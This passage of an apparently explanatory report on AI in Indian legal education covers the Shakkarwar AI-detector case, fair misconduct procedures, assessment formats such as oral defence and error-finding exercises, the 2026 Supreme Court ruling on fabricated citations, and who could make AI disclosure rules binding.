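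That number is the share of the text that Turnitin attributed to AI, not the probability that Shakkarwar had cheated. A panel could easily confuse the two.

Shakkarwar asked the Punjab and Haryana High Court to set the decision aside. According to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, he said the answers were entirely his own and the university had no clear guidelines on AI in submissions. Onmanorama (2024) reports that he also accused the university of breaching natural justice, the basic rules of a fair hearing, by neither hearing him nor supplying documents. The university rejected his claims and said it would report him to regulators for professional misconduct.

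The court closed the case in November 2024. Bar and Bench's *Punjab & Haryana High Court closes plea by law student* reports that the university had issued a revised transcript that passed Shakkarwar in the subject. According to Careers360, the court considered the remaining issues moot because the university had dealt with his main concern. The university's counsel argued that he had concealed an email from the registrar. Siasat's *HC disposes plea of student who allegedly submitted AI-generated assignment* reports that the university said it had chosen not to impose the highest penalty.

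The case set no precedent on AI detectors, though it is sometimes discussed as a test of them. The court did not decide whether Shakkarwar had used AI, whether a Turnitin score can support a finding of misconduct, or whether the university had treated him fairly. His complaints are still a useful list of what a law school should get right before it accuses anyone.

### A fair procedure

#### Starting an inquiry

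The best reason to start an inquiry is evidence that people can check, such as a citation to a case that nobody can find, a quotation that does not appear in the cited judgment, or a disclosure statement that contradicts the student's drafts.

A teacher's suspicion that a student used AI is less reliable than it may feel. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays. Given one AI-written and one human essay, the officers would have rated the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The expert readers in Stowe and colleagues' study were right only 45% to 53% of the time, which is about chance, although they showed no significant bias against any group. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence. A Pragmatic Guide for Educators* describes a test in which researchers at the University of Reading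 submitted ChatGPT's answers in real examinations. The markers almost never flagged them and gave them grades at least as good as the students'.

A detector's flag could reasonably prompt a conversation, but only if the school has tested the product on its own students' work. It can run the test on essays written before November 2022, as Isley and colleagues did with old applications. If a detector flags none of 300 such essays, its false positive rate for those students is probably below 1%. The school should first check that it can legally upload the essays.

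A flag is not a good reason to question a student who disclosed AI language editing, because the editing alone could have caused it.

#### Informing the student

The school should give the student a written allegation that identifies the passages in question and the rule the student may have broken. If the school used a detector at all, it should also provide the detector's full report, its version and its error rate on the school's own essays. The student then needs time to reply, perhaps two weeks, and should be able to bring someone to the hearing.

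Even a full report leaves the student at a disadvantage. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that a detector, unlike plagiarism software, cannot cite evidence for its result. A student given a score of 88% has no alleged source to compare with the essay, as a student accused of copying would. Kant made the same complaint about a number that nobody can explain.

#### Weighing the evidence

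Karr and colleagues recommend that schools look at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's explanation of the work. Research notes and a record of the authorities the student checked would also help. A revision history that shows three weeks of writing, with false starts and reordered sections, is good evidence that the student wrote the paper.

The absence of such a history is not good evidence of cheating, because some students write by hand, work offline, or draft in one program and paste the text into another. A cheat can also produce a history by slowly retyping a chatbot's essay. Schools should therefore tell students before the assignment which records to keep, and should not penalise students for lacking records they were never told to keep.

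An interview can also help if it doesn't repeat the detector's mistakes. The earlier detector with a 10% false positive rate flagged 32 machine-written essays and 16 honest ones. If the panel interviewed all 48 students, and 80% of the AI users explained their essays badly compared with 10% of the honest students, about 26 AI users and 2 honest students would fail both tests. Honest students would make up 6% of those who failed both, down from 33% of those the detector flagged.

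But if the honest students the detector flagged were mostly non-native speakers, many might also struggle in a spoken interview. If 40% of them failed it, about 6 honest students would fail both tests, and the share would be 20%. Two pieces of evidence are much less convincing if both depend on the student's English.

Often the panel doesn't need to decide whether the student used AI. If an essay cites a case that does not exist, the student has broken the duty to check, which is easier to prove than AI use. The Singapore court took this approach with the two lawyers who couldn't say where their fictitious authorities came from.

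#### Deciding the case

A panel of three, including at least one person from outside the course, could decide the case, give written reasons and allow an appeal. The teacher who raised the suspicion should give evidence but not vote. The school has to prove the allegation, so a panel that remains unsure should make no finding.

Someone who doesn't know that a student is suspected of using AI should mark the essay. Otherwise, an honest student could be cleared at a hearing and still lose marks. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and whether AI had written them.

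### Whether AI weakens students' reasoning

Justice Narasimha warned that AI use could weaken students' reasoning. A fair hearing can establish whether a student broke a rule, but not whether AI use has had this effect.

An experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey suggests that AI's effect on learning depends on how the tool works. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), compared three groups practising mathematics. One used a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, another used a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and the third had no AI. During practice, the first group scored 48% higher than the students without AI, and the second scored 127% higher. But in an examination without AI, the first group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without it. The version that gave hints largely avoided this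 harm.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had more trouble quoting from the essays they had just written. This fits Narasimha's concern, but the sample was small, and weaker connectivity during one task doesn't show a lasting loss of ability.

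Neither experiment tested legal reasoning. The Turkish result is still relevant to law schools because the students seemed to be learning until they lost access to the AI. A teacher who sees only take-home essays could miss the same problem. Each of Kant's three suggestions for assessment would make students show what they can do on their own.

### Oral explanation

In the simplest format, each student has a ten-minute conversation with an examiner about an essay they have submitted. The student spends two minutes summarising the argument. The examiner then spends about five minutes asking about one passage, for example why the student preferred one line of cases to another. In the last three minutes, the examiner changes a fact and asks whether the conclusion still holds. For an essay on employers' liability for overwork, the examiner might change the employee to a contractor.

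The changed fact matters most because a student can memorise a summary of a machine-written essay but cannot easily prepare for every variation.

Each student takes 15 minutes, including five for notes and the changeover. A class of 100 takes 25 hours, or just over six hours each if four examiners split the work. Two examiners in every conversation would double the staff time to 50 hours.

Huxham, Campbell and Westwood, in *Oral versus written assessments* (2012), randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions either aloud or in writing. Those who answered aloud got better marks. They may have been able to show more of what they knew, or the examiners may have been more generous in person, so the result doesn't prove that oral examinations measure understanding better. Students tended to be more nervous about the oral test, but the researchers found no evidence that it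 disadvantaged particular groups.

Law schools in India should not rely too heavily on that last finding. An oral examination could penalise students who understand the law but speak English hesitantly. Schools could reduce this risk by giving students the opening questions in writing, allowing notes, and marking reasoning rather than fluency. A student who shares another language with the examiner could use it for a difficult point. An unmarked practice session should help with nerves.

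A student's accent, confidence or reputation can also bias examiners. Individual judgment varies a lot even on written work. One of the five admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' experiment gave nearly every essay the same rating for likely AI use. A common marking sheet and a recording would let a second examiner review a disputed mark. Examiners should not see a detector score beforehand, since it could affect how they interpret an awkward answer.

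An oral examination shows whether students understand an essay, not whether they wrote it. Someone who studied a chatbot's essay carefully could do well. This may be acceptable for a course mark, because the student has learned the material. But a good performance would not settle an allegation that the student broke a rule against AI drafting.

### Defending the authorities

An oral defence tests whether a student has read the cases cited in their essay. The examiner picks three at random and gives the student a copy of each judgment. The student has about three minutes per case to explain what the court decided, find the paragraph that supports the essay, and mention any limit on the rule or any later decision that affects it.

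Checking three authorities at random is usually enough to catch a student who has read few of the sources they cite. If an essay cites 20 and the student has read only 10, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of the three is unread. If the student has read 16, the chance falls to 51%, so the check is much better at detecting students who skipped most of the reading than those who missed a few sources.

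The conversation again takes about 15 minutes with notes and changeover, but the examiner must also know the cases. Reading the relevant parts of three judgments at ten minutes each adds 30 minutes per student, which brings the total for 100 students to 75 hours. A teacher could instead set a topic with a shared list of 20 judgments. Preparing those once takes a little over three hours, so the total falls to about 28 hours, but students no longer practise finding authorities for themselves.

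The argument for this format is that it closely resembles the skill it is meant to test, since advocates have to answer a judge's questions about the cases they rely on. It also directly tests whether students have met the duty to check, and could reveal missing qualifications that a citation checker overlooks. But this resemblance is not experimental evidence that the marks reflect understanding. A student with a good memory for cases might do well despite a poor argument, and one who understands the law might forget a detail under pressure. Letting students consult the judgment during the examination makes such forgetting less of a problem.

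Spoken English matters somewhat less here than in an open conversation, because a student can point to the right paragraph. The examiner's choice of cases could also introduce bias, so it should be random.

### Finding errors in a machine-written answer

For this exercise, the class receives a machine-written legal memo of 20 numbered statements and a set of the judgments it cites. Six statements contain errors, one of each of these kinds:

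- a case that does not exist;
- an altered quotation;
- a real case cited for something it did not decide;
- a summary without an important qualification;
- a judgment that a later court has overruled;
- a wrong time limit from a statute.

Students have an hour, under supervision and without AI, to identify each error, correct it and cite the paragraph or section that proves it. The materials should include the overruling judgment and the statute, so that the exercise tests reading skills rather than access to a database.

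Students should lose marks for flagging sound statements as errors, because otherwise marking everything as wrong would be a good strategy. If a correct answer earns one point and each false alarm loses half a point, a student who flags all 20 statements gets at most 6 points for the errors and loses 7 for the 14 sound statements.

Writing the memo and checking the answer key might take six hours, supervising it an hour and a half, and marking it six minutes per student. For a class of 100 that comes to about 18 hours. The staff time for all the formats, on these assumptions, is:

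| Format for 100 students | Staff hours with one examiner |
|---|---|
| Oral explanation | 25 |
| Defence of each student's own authorities | 75 |
| Defence using a shared list of 20 judgments | About 28 |
| Finding errors in a machine-written memo | About 18 |

Error-finding avoids anxiety about speaking, and markers can work from anonymous scripts, which prevents most personal bias. It can still disadvantage slow readers of English, who may need extra time. It also teaches students a skill they will need whenever they use AI.

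The exercise's main weakness as a test of understanding is that spotting a mistake is easier than building an argument. A student could learn to look for the six usual kinds of error without being able to decide what the law should be on a new set of facts. Teachers could vary the number and kind of errors, and ask students to rewrite one faulty paragraph in their own words. The exercise also needs supervision, because GPT-5 found most of the planted errors in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so a chatbot could earn good marks on a take-home version.

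A school without the staff time to examine every student orally could set the error-finding exercise for all 100 students and have 20 of them, chosen at random, defend the authorities they cited in their own work. This would take about 33 hours. If the school drew a new random 20 for each of five assignments, every student would have a 67% chance of being examined at least once, and the school would not have to suspect anyone first.

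## Who can turn model guidelines into binding rules

A law school can introduce an oral defence or an error-finding exercise on its own authority. A disclosure rule for every law student or advocate in India would have to come from a body with much wider powers. CLEA is a voluntary association, so its guidelines will bind only the schools and journals that adopt them.

### What each body can do

| Body | Source of its power | What it could do with CLEA's model |
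|---|---|---|
| CLEA | Its members' agreement | Publish and promote it |
| Law school | Its founding statute or its university's rules, and its terms with students | Put it in the examination and misconduct rules |
| Journal | Its agreement with authors | Refuse, correct or retract an article |
| BCI | Advocates Act 1961, sections 7 and 49 | Make it a standard for law degrees or for advocates' conduct |
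| University Grants Commission (UGC) | UGC Act 1956, sections 12 and 26 | Turn it into a regulation for universities |
| Supreme Court | Constitution, Articles 141, 142 and 145 | Set rules for its own filings, declare the law, order the BCI to act |

A law school has the most direct control over students, but it has to adopt rules through the right procedure. A student can fairly object to a penalty based on a rule that appears only in a lecturer's email. Colleges affiliated to a larger university usually follow that university's examination rules and may need its consent. State governments also influence what law schools teach. At the Hyderabad conference, Telangana's Advocate General said the state was adding ten subjects to the undergraduate law curriculum, according to EdexLive's *CJI calls for AI guidelines, practical legal training in law schools*.

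The Bar Council of India has the widest reach, since it regulates about 1.8 million lawyers and decides which law degrees qualify someone to practise. Section 7 of the Advocates Act lets it set standards for legal education, in consultation with universities and the State Bar Councils, and its Rules of Legal Education apply those standards to law schools. Its authority over master's and doctoral research is easier to dispute, because those degrees don't qualify anyone to practise.

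The BCI's rules already impose duties to the court on advocates, and the article *Phantom Precedents* treats these duties as grounds for disciplining those who file invented judgments. Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *AI-Hallucinated Citations in Indian Courts* explains that under section 35 of the Act, a State Bar Council must refer a case to its disciplinary committee if it has reason to believe an advocate is guilty of misconduct. The committee can reprimand advocates, suspend them or remove them from the roll.

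New Bar Council of India (BCI) rules on advocates' conduct take effect only if the Chief Justice of India approves them. Kant could approve binding rules on court filings, but the BCI would have to write them first, and he is due to retire on 9 February 2027.

The UGC is better placed than the BCI to regulate dissertations, because its statute covers standards of teaching, examination and research in universities. Its 2018 plagiarism regulations set penalties according to how much of a thesis matches existing work, and a student whose thesis is more than 60% similar can lose their registration. The UGC should not apply a similar scale to AI detector scores, because they come with no matching source to examine.

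The Supreme Court can make rules for cases before it, with the President's approval, and the law it declares binds every other court in India. It has occasionally gone further, as in *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997), where it laid down guidelines on sexual harassment that bound employers until Parliament passed a law. It could in theory do the same for AI, but it declined a petition for such guidelines in December 2025, and in its main judgment on fabricated authorities it left the detailed rules to regulators.

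### The July 2026 judgment

*Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026 INSC 668), which the Supreme Court of India decided on 2 July 2026, began with an unpaid loan that Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed. The bank asked the company law tribunal in Mumbai to start insolvency proceedings against Essel, and the tribunal agreed in August 2024. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, lost her first appeal in September 2025 and took the case to the Supreme Court.

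Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe looked up the six authorities in the tribunal's order. Three citations did not exist. Two were correct, but the judgments did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted. The last gave a different case's reference, and its quoted paragraph did not exist either. Someone who searched only for the references would have found real judgments for three of the six.

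The Court held that an advocate who cites AI-generated precedents without verifying them commits misconduct. A judge who relies on fake precedents commits "a serious lapse", and the resulting ruling is "no decision in the eyes of the law". Higher courts must set such a ruling aside even if the fake material affected it only indirectly. The Court therefore cancelled the orders of the tribunal and the appellate tribunal. It sent the bank's application back for a new decision, preferably within two weeks, and gave no opinion on who should win. It said the judgment does not restrict the rightful use of AI.

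The rule gives judges a strong reason to check their research, but it can hurt a party that did nothing wrong. The bank said its counsel had never cited the fake authorities, yet it lost an order it had held for 22 months. Losing parties also now have a reason to search a long judgment for one bad citation. A milder rule could save decisions that rest on enough genuine authority, but an appeal court would then have to guess what the judge would have decided without the fake ones.

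The Court was more lenient with judges than with advocates. It called an advocate's failure misconduct, which can lead to disciplinary proceedings, but set out no procedure for a judge's lapse. In February, however, in *Gummadi Usha Rani*, it had described a trial court's decision based on fake judgments as misconduct.

For advocates, the Court directed the BCI to form a committee on the submission of fake precedents, prescribe a guiding principle to prevent it, and specify disciplinary action for violations. The same two judges had made a similar request at a hearing in May without passing an order, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court asks BCI to set up expert panel to examine issue*. They wanted the committee to include outside experts and report to the Court. The July direction mentions neither and sets no deadline.

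### What has happened since

As of early December 2026, newspapers and legal news sites do not appear to have reported that the BCI had formed the committee or issued the principle, though it may have done so without publicity.

Choudhury reports in *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations?* that the BCI had already told Parliament, in an answer made public in June, that advocates may use AI but must verify every statute, precedent and quotation from authoritative sources. The BCI added that a machine "neither signs the pleading nor owes duties to the court". Advocates still need to know what counts as adequate verification and what penalty they face for skipping it.

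The BCI can act quickly. On 17 July, fifteen days after the judgment, it issued a circular on how advocates, law students and interns use social media. Law schools must obtain a separate signed undertaking from every student at admission and another before each internship, and must appoint officers responsible for compliance, according to The Indian Express' *Bar Council asks law schools to enforce social media rules*. Schools must also write the circular into their rules on internships, legal aid and moot courts, according to Jagran Josh's *BCI Issues Social Media Guidelines For Advocates, Students; Mandatory Undertaking Introduced* (2026). In a letter on 28 July, the Bar Council of India (2026) gave State Bar Councils three working days to report that they had distributed the circular.

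The circular covers deepfakes and other AI-generated material, but it concerns online conduct, not legal research. The BCI could use the same channels for a disclosure rule, but it should not copy the undertaking, because students make that promise at admission, years before they could disclose how they used AI in a dissertation. Requiring each school to publish a rule and have a way to hear appeals would be more useful.

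A dispute in August shows why some law schools may be wary of BCI enforcement. The BCI told State Bar Councils not to enrol that year's graduates of NALSAR, a law university in Hyderabad, over an alleged campaign concerning Kant's participation in its convocation. Mint's *BCI halts enrolment of NALSAR 2026 law graduates* (2026) reports that the BCI said taking part in the campaign would not automatically disqualify anyone. On 14 August the Supreme Court of India (2026) barred punitive action against NALSAR's students and faculty over the matter while the case continued. The BCI's counsel told the Court that the BCI had withdrawn the disputed circulars.

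That interim order did not settle how far the BCI's powers extend, but the episode shows that the BCI can put a graduate's entry to the profession at risk. Doing so over a missing disclosure statement would be far too severe, and it would give students a strong reason to hide AI use.

Lawyers who spoke to The Indian Express after the July judgment disagreed about the BCI's role. Anshul Verma of SKV Law Offices thought it could define what verification should look like in practice and back that definition with real discipline. Akshat Pande of Alpha Partners wanted it to stay out of the matter because he thought it had trouble understanding most modern aspects of the profession. Verma's proposal fills the more obvious gap, since the Court has made it misconduct to use unverified citations without specifying what a proper check involves. Bringing in outside experts, as the judges wanted in May,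 would partly answer Pande's objection.

Coverage of the Hyderabad speech includes no response from CLEA, any law school or any journal. Only two weeks have passed, so this doesn't show they have rejected the idea. Schools and journals can act without CLEA.

### Rules for research and rules for court

Students carry their research habits into their first jobs, where they often find the cases senior lawyers cite. In *Mavundla v MEC*, a South African case from January 2025, lawyers cited nine cases in an application for leave to appeal, and only two existed. A trainee had done the research and denied using ChatGPT. ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* reports that the judge ordered the attorneys to pay for the extra court appearances themselves and referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers.

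The Supreme Court of India cites a similar English case from 2026, in which a junior associate at the law firm Pinsent Masons accepted an AI tool's invented quotation from a statute and the supervising partners didn't notice.

Shiv Sapra, a partner at the law firm Kochhar & Co, blames part of the problem on older habits. He told NDTV Profit that lawyers rely too much on secondary research and assume someone has already verified each authority (*Supreme Court Warns Of 'Zero Tolerance' For AI Hallucinations In Courtrooms*, 2026). A student who has had to open every judgment for a dissertation is less likely to assume this.

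Law schools should therefore teach students to make the same check that courts expect and to keep the same kind of record. Fraser Valley News Network's *Provincial Court of BC Issues Statement on Using AI in Court* (2026) explains that British Columbia's Provincial Court expects lawyers and litigants to read each law or judgment that an AI tool mentions, link to it where possible, and answer truthfully if a judge asks how they used AI. All of this is easy for someone who took notes during the research.

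The rules for law schools and courts should differ most on disclosure. Every dissertation should carry a statement on AI use, but a court can usually wait to ask for disclosure until something looks wrong, partly because a detailed account of how a lawyer prepared a case could reveal strategy or privileged material. But if the draft Regulations come into force unchanged, law schools will need to teach the court declaration too.

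The consequences should differ as well. A school can let a student correct a false citation in a draft and learn from it, but a client can lose a case because of a false citation in court. Students should also know that the July judgment makes no exception for advocates who admit they used AI.

### An order of work

A school or journal that wants a rule in 2027 could take these steps:

1. **Consult for about six weeks.** A school should include students, librarians and the staff of its legal aid clinic, and a journal should include past authors and the people who check its citations. Asking them to classify ten realistic uses of AI works better than asking whether they like the draft. If half would disclose a translated paragraph and half would not, the wording needs more work.

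2. **Adopt one text.** The body that makes examination rules should approve it, with a start date that gives students notice. A journal can add it to its author agreement. Neither should apply it to work that people submitted earlier.

3. **Train teachers and editors as well as authors.** A two-hour class is enough for everyone to check three authorities, one of them false, and write a disclosure statement. Teachers who have never written one will find it hard to judge a student's.

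4. **Run a trial.** For one semester, or two issues of a journal, authors could correct an incomplete statement without penalty. They would remain answerable for invented authorities, because the duty to check doesn't depend on the new form.

5. **Hear appeals from the first day.** Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear them, within a fixed time. Early appeals will also show which parts of the rule people misunderstand.

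6. **Publish figures.** These could include how many authors disclosed AI use, how many authorities staff checked, how many were false, and how many cases ended in a penalty or a successful appeal. A small school may need to combine several years so that readers can't identify a student.

7. **Revise every year.** A named person should propose changes using the figures and the appeals, and each version should carry a date so that authors know which one applied to them.

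The sixth step need not take long. A school with 200 dissertations could choose 20 at random and check five authorities in each. At five minutes each to find the judgment and compare the quotation, the 100 checks would take a little over eight hours. Full checks at 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours. If none of the 100 were false, the rate of false authorities across all the dissertations would probably be below about 3%, though that limit would be somewhat higher if errors cluster in a few students' work.

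#### Where rules tend to fail

Rules often fail because teachers apply them differently. A student might have one teacher who allows AI summaries, another who forbids them and a third who never mentions AI. Some variation is reasonable, since a first-year exercise and a master's dissertation test different skills. The school can allow it by setting a default and requiring any teacher who departs from it to say so in writing before the assignment, using the school's definitions.

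Lists of permitted tools go out of date quickly. A chatbot that a school approves in January may have a new model, name or privacy terms by June, and the students' word processor may by then include a similar tool. Rules based on activities, such as translating or drafting, last longer. A list is still necessary for confidential material, but it should have an expiry date.

Sanctions that nobody applies are harder to fix. Canada's Federal Court took about 18 months to order its first payment for undeclared AI use. If a school's only penalty is failure, a teacher who thinks that too harsh may not report a student at all. A graded scale would help, starting with a corrected statement and keeping failure for serious or repeated deception. The published figures would then show whether teachers use it.

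### One model for many countries

The same three duties and definitions could apply across the Commonwealth. CLEA could set them out in a core text of two or three pages and let each country or school fill in the language of the statement, the places to look up judgments, the body that hears complaints and the penalties.

Students who study law in one language and read judgments in another should be able to write the disclosure statement in the language of their course. CLEA should have people who know the local law translate its definitions, since a loose translation of "material assistance" could change the rule. Schools should also allow for disability. The BC court's guidance recognises that AI tools help some people with disabilities prepare their cases, and these tools also help some students with disabilities.

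CLEA's model guidelines should not require anyone to buy a database or an AI detector. A researcher without a subscription could meet the duty to check by reading the judgment on a free site and recording which later cases they looked for. If no free site has the judgment, a copy from the court registry or a law library should be enough. Well-funded schools could choose to add commercial citators, which mark overruled cases.

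Regulators also differ between countries. India has one statutory body for both advocates and legal education. Bar and Bench reports that the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, updated its AI guidance in November 2025. A separate regulator authorises solicitors' firms there, and in 2025 it approved Garfield Law, a firm built around AI, after confirming that the firm's system could not propose case law. In British Columbia, lawyers follow guidance from both the Law Society and the court. In South Africa, the judiciary's AI policy was still a draft when ITWeb reported on it, but courts could already refer lawyers for discipline. Model guidelines that named one type of regulator would fit only some of these countries.

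Journals publish authors from all of them. A Kenyan student who turns a dissertation into an article for an Indian journal would have to satisfy the university's rule first and the journal's later. CLEA can't make either accept the other's form, but it could design one disclosure statement that covers both, which the student would update only for changes made since the dissertation.
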